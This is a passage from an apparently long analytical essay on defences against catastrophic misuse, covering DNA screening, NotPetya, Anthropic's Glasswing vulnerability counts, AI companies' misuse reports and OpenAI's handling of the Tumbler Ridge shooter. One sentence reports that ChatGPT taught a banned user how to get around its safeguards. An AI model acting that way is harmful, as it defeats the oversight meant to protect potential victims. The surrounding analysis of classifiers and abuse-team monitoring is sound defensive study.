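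The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies and American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

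Manufacturers want to be regulated because only the companies that follow a voluntary norm bear its costs. A supplier that screens has to pay for the screening and sometimes turns business away, so less careful competitors can sell faster and cheaper. A law that covers every supplier removes that disadvantage.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

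### Norms and defectors

Professional norms probably explain why so few of the thousands of scientists who could misuse a pathogen do so, and why companies screened DNA orders for years though no law required it. But norms do not restrain someone who has decided to break them, and a good reputation may even protect that person from suspicion, since colleagues give a respected expert the benefit of the doubt.

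The norm works against that person only if other people check and somebody acts on what they find. In 1995 the supplier's staff had no law to enforce, but they asked an impatient customer about his experiments and told federal officials, who alerted the local police through the health departments. The psychiatrist who had treated Ivins in the 1970s also suspected him, correctly if the FBI's conclusion is right, but investigators did not ask the psychiatrist for almost seven years.

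## Software security, where everyday and catastrophic defence overlap

Software is the best case for the view that everyday defences also protect against catastrophic misuse, because it can be defended without judging who is a threat. When a company repairs a flaw in its web browser, the repair shuts out both a teenager looking for card numbers and a foreign intelligence service. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whether a gang has locked them for ransom or a saboteur has wiped them. By contrast, a company that sells synthetic DNA has to judge its customers, and a laboratory has to judge its staff.

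### How a flaw gets repaired

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner never intended. Researchers who find one usually tell the program's maintainers privately and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The maintainers use the delay to write a patch, an update that removes the flaw. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing, or until about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

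A patch protects only those who install it. Once details of the flaw are public, attackers can look for everyone who hasn't installed the patch, so users who delay may be in more danger than before.

Other defences limit the damage when an attacker gets in. Segmentation divides a network into parts with few connections between them, so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Recovery means rebuilding systems from backups.

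| Defence | Does it depend on the attacker's motive? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | No | Defenders don't know of the flaw, or users don't install the patch |
| Segmentation | No | One password opens several parts of the network |
| Backups | No | The attacker destroys the copies too |
| Bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw | Yes | The finder would rather use the flaw or sell it |
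| Paying a ransom | Yes | The attacker wants to destroy the files |

A bounty may not win over even an attacker who wants money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he or she had broken into.

### Worms and shared bug-finding tools

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the history of software security as evidence that societies can adapt to dangerous tools without banning them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe internet worms, programs that copied themselves between computers and caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their code automatically, improving their patching and paying bug bounties, while governments did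 not restrict access to computers.

Automated bug-finding tools are a closer parallel to AI. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. For years, such tools have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems they were testing.

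Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that these transitions were not "smooth or painless". For a while attackers had a clear advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They accept that government action might have reduced the harm.

The industry could tolerate a rough transition because a shopping site that goes down can be restored the next day. As with road deaths, the failures happened often enough to learn from, and each did limited damage. This history is good evidence that defenders eventually catch up with a new tool, but weak evidence about how much damage an attacker could do in the meantime.

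### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, the malware behind the drug company Merck's insurance dispute. The attackers hid it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program that about 80 per cent of the country's businesses used. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, describe how it spread from there to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying, because the attackers had designed the malware to destroy data.

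NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had known about for five years and kept to itself. In April 2017, hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, which Microsoft had already patched in newer versions of Windows. In May, a ransomware worm called WannaCry used the same flaw to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour, including many in Britain's National Health Service. Computer owners had now been publicly warned and most had access to a patch, but millions of machines were still unpatched when NotPetya arrived in June.

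NotPetya could enter even patched computers by using passwords taken from an unpatched one (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). A company that patches 99 per cent of its computers prevents about 99 per cent of the loss from a thief who robs them one at a time. But if an attack can spread from any unpatched computer to all the others, a company with 45,000 computers and the same patching rate still has 450 unpatched computers, and the attack may need only one of them.

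The Danish shipping company Maersk, which controlled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had installed the tax program on a computer in Odessa. Its IT managers had warned about old software and poor network segmentation before the attack, and the company had budgeted for a redesign, but nobody carried it out because the improvements did not count towards IT executives' pay. NotPetya stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, and the company reinstalled 45,000 computers after the attack.

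Maersk had backups of most of its servers but no separate backup of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that recorded who could use which system. Each could be rebuilt from the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

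To see how lucky this was, suppose that each of the 150 machines was offline for about nine hours a year, or a thousandth of the time. The chance that at least one was offline at the moment of the attack would be

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. A spare copy on a disconnected drive would have cost Maersk very little.

Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent during the disruption, because staff used paper records and took orders over WhatsApp and personal email. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, though some employees reportedly thought that was too low.

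The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Eight large companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported direct losses of about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost a further $7.3 billion, with most of the losses falling on those that had few other suppliers. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million because it had never fully connected its computer systems, which had the accidental effect of segmenting them.

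Ukraine, the intended target, suffered only a small part of the damage. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, puts the harm there at $560 million. The unintended victims included a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania, which lost its clinical computer system for a week, according to *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system* in Becker's Hospital Review.

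Ordinary defences would have prevented much of this harm. Maersk needed the segmentation that its own staff had proposed and an offline backup, not a special programme against Russian military intelligence. The same two measures would also have helped against a ransomware gang.

### Mythos and the queue of unpatched flaws

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their code before attackers had similar models.

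The partners found flaws much faster than before. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table gives the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, including flaws found by its other models.

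| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

The queue has been growing. About two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over those two months, Anthropic's models found about 11,800 more possible flaws, while maintainers patched about 200. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the flaws already reported to them. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the reports were recent, some flaws will turn out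 not to need a patch, and Anthropic may not notice every repair.

The flaws may also be less dangerous than the headline figures suggest. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability information, examined the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. He also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes, fewer than half the number on its dashboard. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic would not release enough detail for others to check its claims.

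Companies that own their code can work much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Paying more people to review and repair open-source code would therefore probably shorten the queue.

Even a successful repair programme protects better against weak attackers than against strong ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. A petty thief has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one, and an intelligence service with a good AI model has a 50 per cent chance. With n flaws left and a chance p of finding each, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

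1 − (1 − p)^n

Patching a flaw closes it to both attackers, but the flaws that remain help the intelligence service far more than the thief. If defenders repair 90 of the 100 flaws, the thief's chance of finding at least one falls from 63 to 10 per cent, but the service's chance stays above 99 per cent. Even if only one flaw remains, the service has a 50 per cent chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that defenders and attackers search at random. In practice they often find the same flaws, so patching is more useful than the calculation suggests. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

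Much therefore depends on whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that people have so far discovered flaws at a rate consistent with an endless supply. If AI makes new flaws easy to find and the supply doesn't run out, attackers probably gain more. If AI can find most of them, or write software that is provably secure, defenders could gain the advantage. Mozilla could help settle this by publishing how many flaws each new model finds in code that the previous model has already searched.

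Defenders have little time. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

### Hospitals, schools and utilities

A software patch protects a hospital's computers only after the hospital installs it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that hospitals and public utilities often can't take systems offline to update them. Some systems stay unpatched for months or years.

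Finding flaws faster can make an organisation that is slow to install patches less safe for a time. Suppose researchers publish ten serious flaws a year in the software a hospital uses, and the hospital takes six months to install each patch. At any given time, attackers will know of an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 flaws that the hospital has not yet patched. If the rate of discovery triples and the hospital patches no faster, that average will rise to 15.

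Hospitals have good reason to be careful with updates. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries and grounded airlines. Lohn thinks AI could help by testing patches for side effects, which would let organisations install them sooner.

Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which lack the staff to defend themselves. Ransomware is common enough to justify much of the cost of this testing even if no catastrophic attack ever happens.

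### When attackers can renew their tools quickly

Many security products recognise malicious programs that defenders have seen before, rather than removing flaws. After an attack, a security company studies the program and sends its customers a description, called a detection, that lets their software block it. The attacker then has to build something new, which used to take time and money.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group it links to Russian espionage had used AI to automate much of this rebuilding. The company concluded that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now renew their tools faster than defenders can issue detections. None of the attackers in its cyber cases had used a Mythos-class model. Anthropic also found individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

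This finding weakens one of the main advantages of everyday defence, the chance to learn from frequent attacks. If attackers change their tools within hours, lessons from the last attack may be out of date before defenders can use them. Patches are less affected, because a new tool still needs an open flaw or a stolen password to get in. Segmentation and offline backups also work against new tools.

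Cheap, persistent attacks can also make layered defences less reliable, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued in an article summarised in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against four independent layers like those in the airline example, which together miss one attempt in 625, has about an 80 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts give defenders more opportunities to notice the attacker and block the computers behind the attack.

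### Could a cyberattack kill many people?

Lohn writes that cyberattacks have usually been more of a nuisance than a disaster, though this may be changing. He thinks they could in principle poison water supplies or destroy power generators. He warns against taking comfort from the record, because the most skilled states have been at relative peace with one another and may have held back. Terrorists have had less reason to hold back but have lacked the skill. AI could give them enough skill unless it strengthens defences as much.

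The sceptics' best evidence is that past losses have been modest. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* counts 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with combined losses of up to $310 billion after adjusting for inflation. That is about nine times what card thieves took worldwide in 2024. Tom Johansmeyer argues that these losses stay low because the damage can be reversed. A company can often restore software from a copy, whereas repair crews have to reach tens of thousands of damaged places after a hurricane. In *Lights Out* (2025), he adds that blackouts caused by cyberattacks have so far been milder and easier to end than people feared.

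Twenty-one events are a small sample, and when severity is heavy-tailed, even a long record may not include the worst case. The damage is also not always reversible. Maersk could restore its network only because one copy survived, and a backup cannot repair a burnt-out generator or revive a patient who has died.

*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as a model for an attack on the grid. It says nobody died and power returned within days. However, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. A much longer outage could kill many more people, though it would be hard to cause. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* calls a combined failure of power, banking, transport and hospitals unnervingly plausible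 with advances in AI.

A combined failure would be much harder to recover from than the attack on Maersk. Up to 600 people from Maersk and the consulting firm Deloitte worked at once to rebuild Maersk's network. If 100 hospital groups each needed a team that size at the same time, they would need 60,000 people. Many organisations already depend on the same operating systems and a few cloud companies. Lohn warns that if a few AI models write most new software, they could repeat the same flaws everywhere, although developers could instruct them to vary their designs.

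Some protections against physical harm are outside the software. According to CSIS, the controls on purifying chemicals at water treatment plants make a mass release difficult. Operators can also run some equipment by hand. Lohn notes that human operators stand between an attacker and the machinery, and that companies could lose this protection if they replace operators with AI or let their skills fade. A pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose protects people from both sabotage and a tired operator's typing mistake.

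## What AI developers' misuse reports show

AI developers can rarely prevent misuse the way a software patch does, which works against every attacker because no honest user needs the flaw it removes. The knowledge that helps one scientist develop a vaccine could help another make a weapon, so a developer that wants to keep its model useful also has to watch how people use it and judge what they are doing. Abuse teams do this work, and several AI companies now publish reports on what their teams find. These reports are the most direct evidence on whether a team that can handle fraud could also handle someone preparing a mass-casualty attack.

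### From an alert to a ban

The work starts with a signal that something may be wrong, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists several sources. Classifiers automatically flag or block certain requests or outputs. Hash-matching compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Users also send complaints, and human reviewers check some of the alerts.

If an alert looks serious, investigators examine the account's activity and search for other accounts that the same people control. They may then warn the user, or suspend or close the account. Banned users can appeal. The team uses its findings to improve the classifiers, and sometimes passes details to the police or to other AI companies. Sharing with other companies matters because attackers move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly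 finding attackers who used several AI models.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Users appealed 52,000 of the bans, about 3.6 per cent, and Anthropic overturned 1,700, or about one ban in 850.

By comparison, the FBI overturned about 5 per cent of the gun purchase refusals it issued in 2023. Anthropic's lower figure does not show that its bans are more accurate, because someone who wrongly loses a chatbot account may switch to another company's chatbot, and a criminal with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The figures do show that a company can ban people this freely because most wrongful bans cause only inconvenience, much like a declined card payment.

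Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. Using its own scoring system, Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second.

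That rise may be real, but the study includes only accounts on which investigators had enough detail. If investigators became better at documenting serious attackers, the share would go up even if the attackers had not changed. The study also found that counting the techniques an attacker uses, a common way of judging attackers, no longer works well because AI now supplies much of the skill. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

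### A network of fake dates

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud that an abuse team is well placed to stop. An app studio based in China used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their members as human, and users paid to keep talking.

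About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and do other things Claude could not. Some users told an AI persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, and the replies stayed in character.

No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. But the operation generated about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 for each person it reached. A fraud that earns a little from each victim has to reach many people, as the pharmacy spammers did, and investigators can notice activity on that scale even when each message looks harmless.

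Anthropic banned the accounts, told the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and passed information about the apps to Apple and Google. These steps came too late for at least 25,000 people, but they could still protect everyone the studio had not yet reached. A late response to a pathogen release would save far fewer of the people at risk.

### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Several worked on state-supported research, and all the projects could also have had peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers. The scientists themselves may not have known the final purpose. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, as a precedent, because most of its thousands of researchers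 believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

| What the user was working on | What the classifier did | What happened to the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests | Anthropic banned them, but the operator of the platform was back within days |
| Bird flu experiments | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Banned |
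| A grant proposal on viruses related to smallpox | Let the work through | Banned |
| A collection of animal venoms | Let most of the work through | Banned under location rules |
| The redesign of several toxins | Let most of the work through | Banned under location rules |

The classifier worked best on the most serious requests. It blocked every exchange connected with the original proposal on the mosquito-borne virus. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models that cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimated that these models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Uplift, the additional ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI model, was therefore probably small in this case.

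The other three projects met little resistance. One user had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant proposal on the smallpox family in about an hour. It was about weakening a virus, a normal aim of vaccine research, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Anthropic had built it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

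Bans were less effective than the classifier. The operator who had arranged access for the virologists resumed developing the platform within weeks. The platform's users continued to access Claude, which gave editorial help with later papers from the same virus project. Scientists can also turn to another company's more permissive model if Claude refuses to help them. DNA suppliers have the same problem when a customer they turn away goes to a competitor.

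In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic based the bans on rules about where it offers its services. Those rules gave the company a clear reason to act without deciding what the research was for. But they would not have applied to a scientist in Chicago who sent the same requests, or to a lone attacker in a permitted country.

The biology cases also gave investigators much less to notice than the dating network did. A studio needs millions of messages to defraud thousands of people, whereas an expert may need only an hour of help. Some of the biologists left a longer record of activity, though, and the group worth examining can be small. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Investigators can examine that many projects closely, but they could never do so for every biology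 student who uses a chatbot. It is harder to decide what each project is for.

### Why Anthropic wants trusted access

A better classifier would not solve this problem. If a painkiller researcher and a weapons researcher send the same request, the classifier flags both equally often, so an alert does not change the odds that the sender is the weapons researcher. Making the classifier stricter or looser would change how often it blocks each of them by the same amount.

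Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, which means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The company would still apply filters to the most dangerous content and would keep enough data on approved users' activity to detect misuse.

Suppose 10,000 people want help with toxin research and ten of them would misuse it. A classifier that cannot tell the two groups apart has to block 80 per cent of everyone to stop eight of the ten, so it also turns away about 8,000 honest researchers. If identity checks rejected 80 per cent of those who would misuse the help but only 5 per cent of the honest researchers, they would also stop eight of the ten, while turning away about 500 honest researchers.

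The numbers are invented, and the advantage depends on how well a person's identity predicts their behaviour. Checks should work well against a novice who pretends to run a laboratory, like the Ohio man who ordered plague bacteria in 1995, but they would work badly against someone like Bruce Ivins, who had a real laboratory, a government employer and decades of legitimate work. According to Anthropic, the bird flu researcher also worked in a credible institutional setting. A programme that checked only credentials might well have approved both.

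Records of what approved users do could help detect misuse by insiders, since an AI company can see more of a scientist's work than a DNA supplier can. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. That instruction is a reason to ask questions, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished work.

Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert do dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance, and it restricts a wide range of dual-use biology in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. None of the five biology cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, so the cases show how people misused weaker models. A determined expert might gain much more from the strongest ones.

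### Other companies' reports

OpenAI's reports are mostly about fraud and propaganda. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes two scams, four covert influence operations and a group of accounts, probably in China, that sought information about Americans. In one scam, a network in Cambodia used both chatbots and human workers to pose as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. In the other, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had already lost to fraud.

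The company's later reports in 2026 have been similar. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about technology policy. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that the company acted in August against a scam centre in the Cambodian city of Poipet. In October, Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reported that Russian operatives had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for.

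Google's reports concentrate on hacking. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminal planned to use it against many victims at once. Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

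These differences are weak evidence of which company's models people misuse most, or for what, because the reports depend on what each team looks for and chooses to publish. Google's researchers also draw on work for companies that have been hacked, which leads to reports about hacking. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform before September 2026. Other companies may have kept such cases private or failed to recognise them.

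### What the reports cannot show

The most obvious gap in these reports is undetected misuse. A company that bans 1.45 million accounts could be catching 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the people who misuse its models, and readers can't tell which from the number of bans.

Companies could estimate the missing number by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. If one company finds n₁ criminal groups, another finds n₂, and m groups are on both lists, the estimated total is

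N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Anthropic finds 100 groups among those that use both its models and OpenAI's, OpenAI finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The formula gives 400 groups (100 × 80 ÷ 20), but the companies have found only 160 between them. They would have to compare lists before exchanging tips, and even then the estimate would probably be too low, because careless groups are easy for both companies to find. There would be too few mass-casualty attackers to compare in this way. A company could instead hire testers to pose as attackers and count how many its team caught, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with test weapons at airports.

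The reports also lack the totals needed to calculate rates. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report are not typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to work out how common each kind of misuse is. Readers would also need to know how many accounts the classifiers flagged and how many of those turned out to be harmless. The appeal figures do not provide these numbers, because most people who lose an account never appeal.

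It is even harder to tell how much harm a ban prevents. OpenAI says it could not verify how much the Cambodian scammers earned, because its main evidence was what they typed into ChatGPT. It also found that some AI-written propaganda posts had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

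In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort used AI models that the operators ran on their own computers.

No company can ban someone from a model he has already downloaded. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The company closed his account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working. If a downloadable model could give an attacker serious help with a pathogen, the abuse teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might never detect him.

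### Who can check the companies' claims

After Anthropic published its September report, one social media user complained that it made more claims that "cannot be verified" and that the press repeated them without question. Combs quoted the complaint in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* and noted a wider accusation that AI companies spread alarm to show how powerful their models are. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. It also reported that experts want governments to regulate the technology instead of leaving the industry to police itself.

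The complaint is much fairer about biology than about fraud. Anthropic published web addresses and app names from the dating network, which outsiders can look up. The FBI had already warned the public about the fake lawyers in OpenAI's report. For the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many scientific details. It had good reasons, since the details could help an attacker or endanger scientists who may have done nothing wrong. But outsiders have to take the company's word on the cases that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

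A government inspector with access to the records could check them without publishing anything dangerous. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, a report on a mass shooting in Canada, Bond (2026) quoted Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024. Marple complained that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except people who profit from them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

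On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to a school, where she killed five pupils and a member of staff before killing herself. More than 20 other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after she described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot over several days in June 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by The Decoder. The company's automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but management decided only to ban the account.

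O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. The company's rule was to tell the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning. Edelson, the law firm that represents victims and their families, reports in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

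In lawsuits filed in September, the families' lawyers gave a different account of who made the decision. They alleged that OpenAI's safety team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the executive in charge of public relations and policy overruled the team. Bond reports that the company called this absolutely false and denied that public relations played any part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. By late October no court had established who made the decision, how specific the conversations were or whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

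The attacker also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company discovered the account only after the police had released her name. In September an American journalist revealed some of her conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

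OpenAI's abuse team found and banned a user who had broken the rules, as such teams do every day. A ban can shut down a scammer who needs the service to reach victims. But a person can fire a gun without a chatbot, so the ban did little to protect the people this user might attack. Protecting them required someone outside the company to know about her.

### When a company should call the police

We can apply the bank's rule for refusing payments to this decision. Suppose that an attack would kill five people, that a police visit would prevent it half the time, and that a visit to a harmless user costs $10,000 in police time, distress and lost privacy. If we value each life at $10 million, as in the airline calculations, a company should report a user whose chance of attacking is p when

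p × 0.5 × 5 × $10 million > (1 − p) × $10,000

This is true when p is above about 1 in 2,500. In the earlier example of threat assessment, a person who had only made a threat had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking, which is below that threshold. Someone who still caused concern after a quick check had a 1 in 625 chance, which is well above it. A company that waits for a credible and imminent plan therefore probably waits too long.

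The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of reporting more people. If companies sent the police too many names, officers would have less time for each, and each visit would be less likely to prevent an attack. People struggling with violent thoughts might also stop telling a chatbot about them, and some would lose a chance to be directed to help. These are good reasons to have trained assessors choose which cases to report, but they don't justify a threshold as high as OpenAI's was.

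OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referral. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that the company can refer someone even if they have not named a target, a method and a time. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

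The letter says that work on the criteria began several months earlier, which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If the new rules were in force before 10 February, the company could have found the attacker by applying them to accounts it had already banned. The minister said afterwards that OpenAI had agreed to review its old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. Such a review would take little work because the company has already identified these users.

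Even if OpenAI had promptly reported the shooter to the Canadian police, they might not have prevented the shooting. Several agencies knew about the Southport attacker and still failed to stop him. But the Canadian police could have combined a report with whatever else they knew about her, while OpenAI's reviewers had only her conversations.

In September the government of British Columbia also sued OpenAI, seeking repayment of public money spent after the attack and a court order changing how the company handles violent conversations. The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon points out in 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that searches for dangerous users may bear more responsibility than one that never searches. Courts could therefore give companies a reason to search less, unless the law also requires them to search.

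Marple favours a legal duty to report violent threats. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for greater openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A similar duty for threats would be harder to write because a future attacker and a crime novelist could type the same violent sentence, whereas an image of child abuse is illegal whoever uploads it.

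## Separate institutions for everyday crime and mass-casualty threats

Local police and company abuse teams spend most of their time on everyday wrongdoing. For the most serious threats, governments and companies have often set up separate institutions with their own staff, rules and tests. If security professionals treat mass-casualty attacks as a different problem, that could be evidence that everyday defences don't work against such attacks.

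### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

Police forces tend to send officers where crime has already happened. In 1989 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that about 3 per cent of addresses in Minneapolis accounted for half of all calls to the police, and many forces now concentrate patrols on such places. An American nuclear plant would get almost no protection under this approach, because no armed group has ever stormed one.

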